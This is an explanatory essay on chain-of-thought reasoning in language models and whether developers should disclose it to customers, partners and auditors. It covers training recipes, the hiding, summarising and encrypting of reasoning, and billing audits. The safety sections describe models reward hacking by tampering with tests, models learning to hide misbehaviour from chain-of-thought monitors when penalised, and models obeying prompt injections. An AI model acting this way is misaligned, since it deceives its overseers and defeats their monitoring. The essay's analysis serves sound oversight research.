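# Whether AI developers should reveal their models' chain of thought to business partners, customers and auditors

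## What is a model's chain of thought, and what about it can be disclosed?

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model generates while working towards its answer. Given a hard arithmetic problem, a model may write several hundred words of working before its reply, in which it tries an approach, checks it, corrects it and tries another. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to write such working at length, and other developers soon released reasoning models too. Most of them hide the working from the customers who pay for it. Developers disagree with their customers, with the companies that host and resell their models, and with the outside bodies that test them about whether they should reveal it, and to whom. Part of the disagreement comes from confusion over what exactly the developers are withholding.

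### One token at a time

A language model generates text in small units called tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all commercial models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed stack of layers. The network takes in all the text so far, each layer processes the output of the layer below it, and the top layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes this distribution as p(· | x₁, …, xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens so far. Software picks a token from the distribution (in the simplest scheme, the most likely one), appends it as xₙ₊₁, and runs the whole network again on the longer sequence, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

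Every run passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question. This limits how many operations the network can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before, but puts little limit on how much arithmetic it can do in parallel. Written steps loosen the limit on sequence because a token that comes out of the top layer goes back in at the bottom on the next run. If the token records an intermediate result, the next run can continue a calculation too long for one run. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a standard transformer has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones.

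Li and colleagues proved a version of this. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only the narrow class of problems that very shallow logic circuits can solve. With T written steps, the same transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model is still limited to that narrow class. The researchers also trained transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each stage depends on the one before. Models that answered directly needed a very large number of layers or failed, while models that wrote out the stages succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

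A model can do some calculation without writing it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest calculation a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculated upper bounds ranging from 4,490 successive elementary operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. These bounds are little guide to how much of that capacity the models use, but several thousand operations is enough that some reasoning may never reach the text. The depth also depends on a model's design. A network that fed its internal state back into itself, instead of tokens, could run long calculations without producing readable text along the way.

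Reasoning before answering has a large but uneven effect on ordinary test questions. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three small open models the same questions under two conditions. They either answered at once, with a limit of a few dozen tokens on most tests, or reasoned first, with up to 2,048 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 23.1% correct to 91.1%. Across both mathematics tests and all three models, the gain was 54 to 68 percentage points. It was only zero to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests that rely on recalled knowledge, though the models may have seen some of those questions in training. On a programming test, reasoning first raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29. Kurtulush took the hypothesis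 from a theorem that applies only to prompts far longer than any that could physically exist, so the measurements are a better guide to everyday use than the theorem.

### From a prompting trick to a training method

Researchers first got models to write out their steps through prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight examples before each question, each showing the working before the answer. PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, solved 56.9% of the GSM8K math problems with these examples and 17.9% with examples that gave only the answers.

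Two of their controls help explain why it worked. When the model wrote only a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra runs of the network but nowhere to record a result, it did about as well as with no working at all. The same happened when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So the intermediate content is what helps, and it has to come before the answer. That content need not be sound reasoning, however. Li and colleagues cite work in which examples containing incorrect steps still helped.

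Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question, then gave the model's response back to it with a second prompt asking for the final answer. This raised an OpenAI model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% but slightly lowered its score on a test of common-sense questions. In all of this work, the chain of thought was part of the output, so anyone who could run the prompt could read it.

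OpenAI trained o1 to reason step by step without a prompt asking for it. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm", which has the model try things and strengthens whatever earns a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a hard competition exam for American school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement doesn't disclose the training data or the rewards.

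The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish its recipe, four months later, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The core of it, for a first model named R1-Zero, goes like this:

1. Take a problem with a checkable answer, in mathematics, coding or logic.
2. Have the model write 16 separate attempts, each consisting of a stretch of reasoning and then an answer.
3. Score each attempt by rule. It earns a reward for a correct answer, and an equally weighted one for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers.
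4. Compare each score with the other 15: subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the above-average attempts become more probable and the below-average ones less so, with limits on how far a single update can go.

Suppose all 16 attempts use the markers properly and four are right. Each correct attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update pushes the model towards whatever the four had in common. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the answers have no effect on the update. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions. The model's score on the same 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length.

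The rules in this recipe score only the answer and the markers, not the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added further training stages, which included example reasoning in a conversational style and a reward for staying in one language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. How readable a model's raw reasoning is therefore depends partly on choices its developer made in training. DeepSeek's paper shows one way to build such a model, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI built o1, and OpenAI's method may have been quite different.

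### How software separates the reasoning from the answer

The same network produces the reasoning and the answer in one continuous stream of tokens, separated by special markers that the model has learned to produce. In the format that OpenAI documents for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each message is labeled with a channel. The "analysis" channel contains the chain of thought, the "final" channel contains text for the user, and the "commentary" channel mostly contains requests to outside tools. In OpenAI's example, the model is asked for the sum of 2 and 2. It emits the marker for the analysis channel, a brief note that this is simple arithmetic, and an end marker. It then opens the final channel and writes the sum with its result, 4.

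A small program reads the model's output as it arrives and, when it finds the analysis marker, sends the text that follows down a separate path. Ronacher (2026) stresses in *What Is Reasoning* that the hidden part is text like the rest, and that its destination is a convention the model learned in training. The practice is a little older than o1. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item from the time of o1's release, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was already wrapping some of its model's output in a thinking tag and hiding it from users.

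Whoever runs that program decides who sees what. A company that installs gpt-oss on its own machines can read the raw reasoning, though OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing it to end users. With o1 or Claude, the developer runs the program and decides what others see.

### One question, worked through

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, uses the question of the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The classical method is Euclid's. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the remainder when one goes into the other, so each pair can give way to a smaller pair until nothing remains:

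- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, so continue with 462 and 147.
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, so continue with 147 and 21.
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so stop.

The last divisor, 21, is the answer. Each line needs the remainder from the line above, which is why writing out the steps helps.

The customer's program gets back a response in two parts, a thinking block and a text block. The text block holds the answer and any explanation Claude includes. On Anthropic's current models, the thinking block is empty by default. A customer who asks gets a summary written by a different model, and in the guide that summary consists of the method's name, three division lines like those above and the result. The thinking block also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer cannot read but sends back unchanged with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it left off. No setting returns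 the raw reasoning in readable form, though Anthropic charges for all of it.

OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* gives some idea of how much of the output is hidden. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, and in the guide's sample they make up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. The customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only the other 162.

### What a developer can reveal, and to whom

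Several different things could change hands here, and the divisor question shows how little they resemble one another.

| What a developer could disclose | What it amounts to in the divisor example | Who already gets it, for at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Every token the model generated before its answer | Anyone who runs gpt-oss or DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reasoning summary | Three divisions and a result | Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI who ask for it |
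| Encrypted reasoning | A string of characters that only the developer can decode | Customers of both companies |
| Count of reasoning tokens | One number | Customers of OpenAI, with each response |
| Training methods | Nothing about this question; the data, rewards and procedures behind all the model's answers | Readers of *DeepSeek-R1* |

A raw chain of thought is the text a model produced while working on one particular answer. A reader can check it for the point where a calculation went wrong, or for signs that the model was doing something its answer conceals, provided the text reflects what really produced the answer, which is disputed. Training methods are knowledge of how to build the model. A reader could go through a million of o1's raw chains of thought without finding OpenAI's reward rules or training data stated in them. Disclosing the text can still help a rival, which can train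 its own model on it, a practice known as distillation, and so acquire some of the original model's ability without learning how it was trained.

Who receives the material matters as much as what it is. Publication reaches everyone, including competitors, and a developer cannot take it back. Disclosure to paying customers is nearly as open, since competitors can usually sign up too. A business partner, meaning a company with a contract to invest in, host, resell or build on a developer's models, can promise confidentiality but may also be developing its own models. An outside auditor, a person or body independent of the developer that tests a model or checks claims about it, can make the same promise and normally has no competing product. Governments can request disclosure or require it by law. Some also run testing bodies, such as the British and American AI safety institutes, which OpenAI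 gave early access to o1. A developer might sensibly give one of these recipients what it refuses another, so whether it should reveal a chain of thought depends on what it would disclose and to whom.

Public argument about OpenAI's o1 has mostly concerned whether customers can see the text of its chain of thought. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison called it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt and have key details of how the model handled it hidden from him. OpenAI's dispute with Microsoft, its investor and business partner, was about training methods. In late 2024 Microsoft pressed OpenAI to document how it had made o1 reason, and reportedly did not get what it asked for. Showing every customer every reasoning token would have fully answered Willison's complaint, but it would not have given Microsoft that documentation.

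## How much of the reasoning do customers see?

OpenAI has withheld o1's raw reasoning from customers since the model's release. ChatGPT users saw a summary of it, while companies that used o1 through the API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model, got only the answer. Most of the large developers now do something similar, although Anthropic and xAI, which develops the Grok models, showed customers the full text for a while.

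### From showing everything to showing nothing by default

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and let customers read its whole chain of thought. DeepSeek's guide for programmers said they could "view, display, and distill" the text, which amounted to permission to train other models on it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay from mid-2025, describes the visible reasoning as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western developers to open up their own models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking. So did xAI's Grok 3 mini in April, according to the *xai grok 3 mini beta model card* that Box, a file-storage company, wrote for customers using the model through its service. The timing of these releases fits the essay's account but is weak evidence of cause, since both models were presumably well advanced before R1 came out.

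The period of full access was short. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells Claude. Its *Differences in thinking across model versions* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models that followed in May 2025 returned a summary. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, from the same year, also give customers a summary at most. xAI was less consistent. Customers who used Grok 4.1 through Google's cloud service got a count of the reasoning tokens but none of the text, according to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*. Those who used the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 through Oracle got a summary, according to Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1*.

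In 2026 Anthropic stopped showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning by default. Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, customers who turned thinking on received a summary unless they opted out. From Opus 4.7 onwards, they receive an empty thinking block unless they opt in.

The table gives the standard terms in late 2026, according to the developers' own guides. These are the OpenAI and Anthropic guides, Google's *Gemini thinking*, SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* (xAI now calls itself SpaceXSI in its guide) and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. Special contracts can differ.

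| Developer | Reasoning text a customer gets without asking | What it can ask for | Raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | A summary, for some models only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organization | Not available |
| Anthropic, newest models | None | A summary | Not available |
| Google | None | A summary | Not available |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | A summary, in the company's sample request | An encrypted copy, which some requests return anyway | Not available |
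| DeepSeek, V4 models | The full chain of thought | Shorter reasoning, or none | Returned with the answer |

Google's guide covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, and Google's cloud documentation lists summaries for all later models, including Gemini 4.

### Models that customers run themselves

Customers who run an open-weight model themselves can see its raw reasoning once their software has found where it starts and stops. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, looks for the reasoning in a separate field of the response or between the thinking tags that models such as R1 write around it. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, reasoning in tags needs no special setup. But many companies use open-weight models through a hosting service and see only what the host passes on.

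When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it asked such hosts to return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it, and it added a field for the raw text to its own response format, next to the field for a summary. It advises them not to show the raw text to end users, because the text may contain harmful material or repeat the operator's private instructions to the model. It recommends showing a summary instead, written by a second model that also blocks harmful content, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT.

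Under OpenAI's approach, a company that builds a service with gpt-oss reads the raw reasoning but its users don't, while with GPT-6 neither the company nor its users can read it. OpenAI's other reasons, to do with safety monitoring and competitors, would have to explain this difference, because the worry about revealing private instructions doesn't apply to the company that wrote them.

### A second model writes the summary

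A separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning while Claude is still writing, and Claude never receives the summary. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas and adds little delay.

Summaries are easy to mistake for the raw chain of thought because summarizers often write in the first person. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer asks GPT-6.2 Astra for the capital of France and gets a one-sentence answer with a summary of the reasoning. In the summary, "I" note that the answer is Paris, consider adding a hint of the city's charm and decide to be brief. Another model wrote that summary, and the customer can't check it against the original reasoning.

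Reasoning summaries vary considerably in detail. In xAI's sample for Grok 4.7, the question is the impact speed of a projectile launched from a 45-metre cliff, and the summary goes through the whole energy calculation, arrives at 42.4 metres per second and explains why the launch angle makes no difference. Other summaries are only headings. In July 2026, after summaries had disappeared from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a customer posted *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* on the company's forum. The customer gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same puzzle, to find one counterfeit coin among twelve in three weighings, through both Codex and the paid API, asking for detailed summaries each time. The Codex summary consisted of five titles, such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy", while the API summary had full paragraphs about what the answer needed to make clear.

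The customer found no announcement of the change in the Codex release notes. *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, another customer's post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 3 Pro suddenly stopped returning summaries for one kind of request while still returning them for another. These are only two complaints, and the second may describe a fault, but they suggest that a company shouldn't build anything important on summaries, since the developer can change their contents at any time.

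### How encrypted reasoning works over several turns

A model keeps no memory between requests. It processes the whole conversation each time, and if its earlier reasoning is missing, it has only its earlier answers to work from. This matters most for agents, which may call a dozen tools during one job and need a record of why they made the last call. The encrypted copy of the reasoning lets the model use its earlier reasoning in later requests.

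OpenAI's guide uses the example of a customer who first asks the model to find a likely bug in some code and then asks it to fix the bug. If OpenAI isn't storing the conversation, it goes roughly like this:

1. The customer's program sends the first request. The model writes its reasoning, perhaps several thousand tokens, and then an answer that names the bug.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the reasoning and returns the encrypted string together with the answer, plus a summary if the customer asked for one.
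3. The program saves everything it received, in the original order.
4. When the customer asks for the fix, the program sends the whole history: the first request, the encrypted string, the first answer and the new request.
5. The server decrypts the string and puts the raw reasoning back into the text that the model reads.
6. The model carries on from its earlier working, and the server encrypts whatever new reasoning it writes.

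Customers can't insert reasoning of their own. If a program puts text in the empty field that Anthropic returns, the server ignores it and uses the encrypted version. Customers can avoid handling the encrypted strings by letting OpenAI or Google store the conversation and sending only a reference number with the next request. Sending the encrypted strings back suits companies that have arranged for OpenAI to keep none of their data.

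DeepSeek sends the reasoning to the program as ordinary, unencrypted text, and the program sends it back the same way. If the model used a tool, the program has to include that reasoning in every later request, or the server rejects the request.

The conditions on using the encrypted strings have tightened over 2026. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning that either of them wrote, so a customer who moves a conversation from Fable 5.2 to a cheaper Claude model loses all of it. On Anthropic's newest models, the server may reject a request if the customer has edited an earlier message. OpenAI removes the stored reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models or to a less capable one. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also does so if the customer rewrites something earlier in the conversation. OpenAI calls these removals a safeguard against distillation,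 but they can also affect honest customers, such as one who trims a long tool result to save money without realizing that the reasoning after it will be removed too. OpenAI does report each removal and its cause in the response.

The customer may also pay for the hidden text more than once. Anthropic's recent models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation by default. Anthropic charges for that reasoning as output when the model generates it, then as input each time the model processes it again.

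### What customers lose, and what developers reply

Willison objected to o1's hidden reasoning mainly because it makes debugging harder. For someone who builds on language models, he wrote, "interpretability and transparency are everything". If a long prompt goes wrong, the developer can see that from the answer, but not why it happened.

In an example from DeepSeek's guide, a customer asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the model calls one tool for the date and another for the weather. When the customer then asks about Guangzhou, the model calls only the weather tool. The reasoning shows that this was not a mistake, because the model already had the date from the previous question. If it had reused an outdated date from a conversation the day before, the reasoning would have shown the error. With a Claude or GPT model at the default settings, the customer would see the tool call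 without an explanation.

Developers reply that a summary is enough for this purpose. Google recommends reading its summaries to understand failures and improve prompts. They have a point, particularly since raw reasoning can be long and messy, as R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was. A summary of the Guangzhou reasoning would very probably have mentioned the date. But Anthropic's documentation supports part of Willison's point. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of thinking are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic describes them as "particularly helpful for prompt engineering", the work of finding instructions that get good results. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, summarizes from the first token.

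The argument for returning none of the reasoning is speed. If a program won't display the reasoning, the server can skip sending it, and the answer starts to arrive sooner. Anthropic is clear that this saves time, not money. It is a reasonable default for a program that nobody is watching, and a customer who wants the summary can turn it on with one setting. For people who are watching an agent work, Anthropic offers short progress notes between tool calls. In one example from its guide, the agent reports that it has confirmed that some code never refreshes an expired login token, and that it is now editing the file to fix this. Such notes help people follow what the agent is doing more than why.

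A customer might try to get around this by telling the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. One commenter in the Codex thread suggested roughly that, using OpenAI's older interface and a custom reasoning loop. However, several recent Claude models may refuse requests for their internal reasoning, and Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning extraction".

Developers will find concerns about trust harder to answer than concerns about debugging. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have no tools for judging how faithful a summary is to the text behind it. A summary that left out a doubt or a shortcut would read just as fluently as one that kept it. The essay argues for graduated access, in which companies that use AI in critical work can read the full reasoning and the general public doesn't need to. Its case rests partly on the idea that raw reasoning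 shows why a model answered as it did, though it calls the evidence on this mixed. If raw reasoning doesn't show this, giving customers access to it would remove the errors that summaries introduce, but the reasoning still wouldn't explain the model's answers. Customers would still be better off, because they could test for both problems.

### Checking the bill

Reasoning tokens cost the same per token as visible output. Anthropic's strongest general model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If a customer sends a 1,000-token question and the model reasons for 6,000 tokens before giving a 300-token answer, the customer pays 26 cents, of which 24 cents is for reasoning.

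| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost | Readable by the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and instructions | 1,000 | $8 | $0.008 | Yes |
| Reasoning | 6,000 | $40 | $0.240 | No |
| Answer | 300 | $40 | $0.012 | Yes |
| Total | 7,300 | | $0.260 | |

The customer can't inspect 92% of what it pays for. The same request would cost 32.5 cents on GPT-6 Astra, at the input and output prices of $10 and $50 listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the hidden share would be the same because both companies charge five times as much for output as for input. A hundred thousand such requests to Fable 5.2 would cost $26,000, including $24,000 for text that only Anthropic has seen. If the reported count of reasoning tokens were 10% too high, the customer would pay an extra 2.4 cents per request, twice the price of the answer.

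These proportions are fairly typical. In the coin puzzle, 2,588 of the 3,305 output tokens were reasoning. When OpenAI's o4-mini solved a word problem about a ship's speed in 2025, 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens billed were reasoning. OpenAI warns that a model can reach the customer's token limit while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. It suggests that customers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

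The ship example comes from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who worry that the company counting the hidden tokens profits from a higher count. They cite an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning, and calculate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would have added over $12,000 to the bill. They report no case of a developer doing this.

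Their remedy, called PALACE, is a small language model that reads a question and its answer and estimates how many reasoning tokens came in between. It works as follows:

1. The developer releases a sample of questions and answers together with the full reasoning, so that the true lengths are known.
2. The researchers train a small model, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to predict the length of the reasoning. Its input is the question, the answer and the number of tokens in each.
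3. They train it further on one subject at a time, such as mathematics or coding, by the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If the true length is y and the model predicts ŷ, the reward is max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y). When the true length is 4,000 tokens, a prediction of 3,000 earns 0.75, and a prediction of 8,000 or more earns nothing.
4. A second, simpler program sorts each incoming question by subject and picks the matching version of the model.
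5. The auditor compares the estimates with the counts on the bill. One odd request means little, but many of them, or a large gap in the total, would suggest padding.

Wang and colleagues tested this on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and from a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, because they could count its true length. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 33% of the truth. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, PALACE was correct on 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding tasks. A much simpler predictor, given only the lengths of the question and answer, was correct on 68% of general questions and 27% of mathematics problems, so using the content improves the predictions.

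The 88% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also sorted the general questions into five groups of about equal size by the length of the reasoning, and three of the five groups fall between 500 and 1,100 tokens. Somebody who guessed 800 every time would be within 33% of the true length whenever it was between about 600 and 1,190 tokens, which covers at least two-fifths of the questions and probably more than half. The mathematics problems are the better test because their reasoning ranges from under 2,000 tokens to over 10,000.

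Errors on single requests matter less to a customer than the error on the total, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. PALACE's total was off by about 5% on general questions, 7% on mathematics, 8% on coding and 17% on medical questions. On the $24,000 of hidden reasoning above, a 7% error is nearly $1,700, and a customer couldn't tell padding smaller than that from estimation error. The simple predictor did better on this measure, with errors of 1% to 2% in every subject. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the predictor having learned the average length for each set of questions. If a customer's questions were harder than average, it would make an honest bill look inflated.

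The bigger obstacle is that PALACE first needs the developer to release samples of raw reasoning, with some guarantee that its own model wrote them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold that text. DeepSeek publishes it, so its customers can already check their bills without PALACE, by counting the tokens.

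## What safety reasons do developers give for hiding it?

On the day it released o1, OpenAI explained why it was hiding the model's chain of thought. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It said nothing more about user experience, and competitive advantage is a commercial reason. Most of the explanation was about monitoring.

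OpenAI hoped to use the raw reasoning to "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that it was manipulating a user. This would work only if the reasoning was legible and faithful to what actually led to the answer, and OpenAI presented both as assumptions. The model also had to be able to write freely, so OpenAI ruled out training the reasoning to follow its content policies or to please users. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things that OpenAI didn't want customers to read, so it hid the text. OpenAI admitted that this had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them with the summary and by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer.

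A year later, in the *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI gives "unaligned content" and competition as reasons for hiding the text, but not monitoring. I wouldn't read much into the omission, since the reasons appear in one sentence in a list of definitions. OpenAI is still interested in monitoring, which *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an important part of the company's safety strategy.

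### The monitoring argument, step by step

OpenAI's explanation took only a few sentences. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, supplied much of what it left out. Their position paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, among others. Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. A model's reasoning is informative only if the model writes it freely, without reward or penalty for how it reads.
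2. Text that customers can see has to meet content standards, because a developer otherwise risks lawsuits and bad publicity.
3. To make the text meet those standards, the developer will train on it.
4. That training teaches the model to write acceptable reasoning, and it may go on doing whatever the reasoning used to reveal.
5. So a developer that wants informative reasoning should neither train on it nor show it.

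Step 1 follows from how reasoning models learn. In a recipe like DeepSeek's for R1-Zero, the reasoning affects the reward only by making the answer better or worse. Answers that admit to cheating lose reward, so training gradually removes such admissions from the answers but not from the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues report that models' reasoning often contains open statements of misbehavior, such as "Let's hack", when the models exploit a flaw in how they are scored.

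OpenAI reasoned that the chain of thought had to stay hidden because, left untrained, it might be unpresentable. Korbak and colleagues worried about the reverse, that showing the text would create pressure to train on it. OpenAI's argument only justifies hiding unpresentable text, which a filter could also do.

### What happens when a developer penalizes bad thoughts

OpenAI tested step 4 in 2025 and summarizes the result in the documentation for gpt-oss. Reading a model's reasoning helped to detect misbehavior, but when models were trained directly to keep "bad thoughts" out of their reasoning, they could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave.

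This can happen without the model planning to deceive, as some arithmetic with DeepSeek's recipe shows. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a coding task. Eight fail, four solve it honestly, and four pass by tampering with the tests. In two of the four cheating attempts, the model mentions the tampering in its reasoning.

| Attempts | Number | Weight if only passing counts | Weight if admitting to cheating cancels the reward |
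|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Solved honestly | 4 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Cheated and said so | 2 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Cheated silently | 2 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

With the penalty, training discourages the open cheats as strongly as the failures, but it encourages the silent cheats as strongly as the honest solutions, and more strongly than it did without the penalty. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that some cheating attempts don't mention the cheating and that the penalty depends on the mention.

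OpenAI's result is good evidence that training can have this effect, but weaker evidence about how much training it takes or whether milder kinds of training have it too. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded R1 for staying in one language, which is very different from penalizing the content a monitor looks for.

Some training on the reasoning may even make it easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their output. They measured this by mutual information, I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y before reading the reasoning Z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If the reasoning is equally bland whether the model goes on to help with a dangerous request or refuse it, the mutual information is close to zero. The training uses no monitor, so the model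 doesn't learn to evade one.

They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. On models without this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. So "never train on the reasoning" is too broad, though still a sensible default. But the finding doesn't support showing the reasoning, because customers and lawyers would press for presentable reasoning, which is often less informative.

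### Does showing the reasoning lead to training on it?

I think step 3 is the weakest part of the argument, because developers have shown raw reasoning without training it to look good.

Anthropic showed users the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to this text, and warns that users might find it detached and see wrong or half-formed thoughts. If the reasoning strayed into subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part and told the user that the rest was not available, but Claude could still write and use the hidden text. Anthropic also raised a version of OpenAI's worry, that models might learn to hide their thoughts if they learned in training that those thoughts would be displayed, but called this much more speculative than its other concerns.

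Similarly, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning, partly so that others could monitor and study it, and left the filtering to the companies that run the model. OpenAI could presumably filter the reasoning of its commercial models itself.

However, Anthropic showed the full chain of thought for only about three months, too short a time to tell whether pressure to make it more presentable would have built up. With gpt-oss, complaints about an ugly chain of thought would go mostly to the company running the model. DeepSeek comes closest to a real example of the feared pattern, since it showed customers R1's reasoning and had also trained that reasoning to be more readable. But this training was about style and language, and DeepSeek might have wanted readable reasoning even if customers couldn't see it.

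Showing the chain of thought can also affect training indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the people who rate a model's replies can see its reasoning, their opinion of the reasoning will influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings then passes the preference on to the model, even if the reward model only reads answers. The same would happen if a developer trained on thumbs-down clicks from customers who had read the reasoning. A developer can avoid this by using ratings only from people who saw the answer alone, but it could forget to exclude the others.

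Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers make the reasoning visible so that users could report problems. They decided neither to recommend this nor to advise against it, because it "could backfire" by creating pressure to make the text look safe. That seems about right to me for the general public. Hiding the text removes the temptation to make it look safe, but a firm policy against grading it would serve the same purpose if the developer could keep to it.

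The argument is much weaker against showing the reasoning to a business partner or an outside auditor. Lawsuits, headlines and complaints come from publication, and readers bound by confidentiality cause few of them. An auditor could create some pressure, for example by reporting that a model's reasoning reveals cheating on a training task. If the developer repeatedly fixes such tasks and retrains, it may end up selecting models whose reasoning reveals less. But the developer's own monitoring carries the same risk, and OpenAI hid the reasoning to keep that monitoring possible.

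### OpenAI graded the reasoning by accident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, against its own rule, some of its graders had been able to read the chain of thought while it trained several GPT-5 models. A grader is a language model that scores the record of an attempt, and the score feeds into the reward. SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, a Spanish-language news report, states that GPT-5.5 was not among the affected models.

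| What the graders did | Models affected | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded useful work over a whole attempt | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini | Under 0.6% and under 1.5% |
| Penalized unnecessary requests for confirmation | GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | No figure reported |
| Penalized successful prompt injections | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | Under 0.3% |

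The shares are small, but this mistake is a particular concern in the last row, which covers prompt injections, instructions planted in something the model reads, such as a web page. Models that obey one often say so in their reasoning, for example by writing that they are transferring money because the website told them to. A grader that can read the reasoning can easily penalize attempts that include such a statement, but may miss the ones that don't.

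OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training was unlikely to have done much harm. It compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no difference it could easily measure. Its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Rerunning the training of GPT-5.4 Instant left that measure unchanged, but OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it graded the reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined didn't change substantially.

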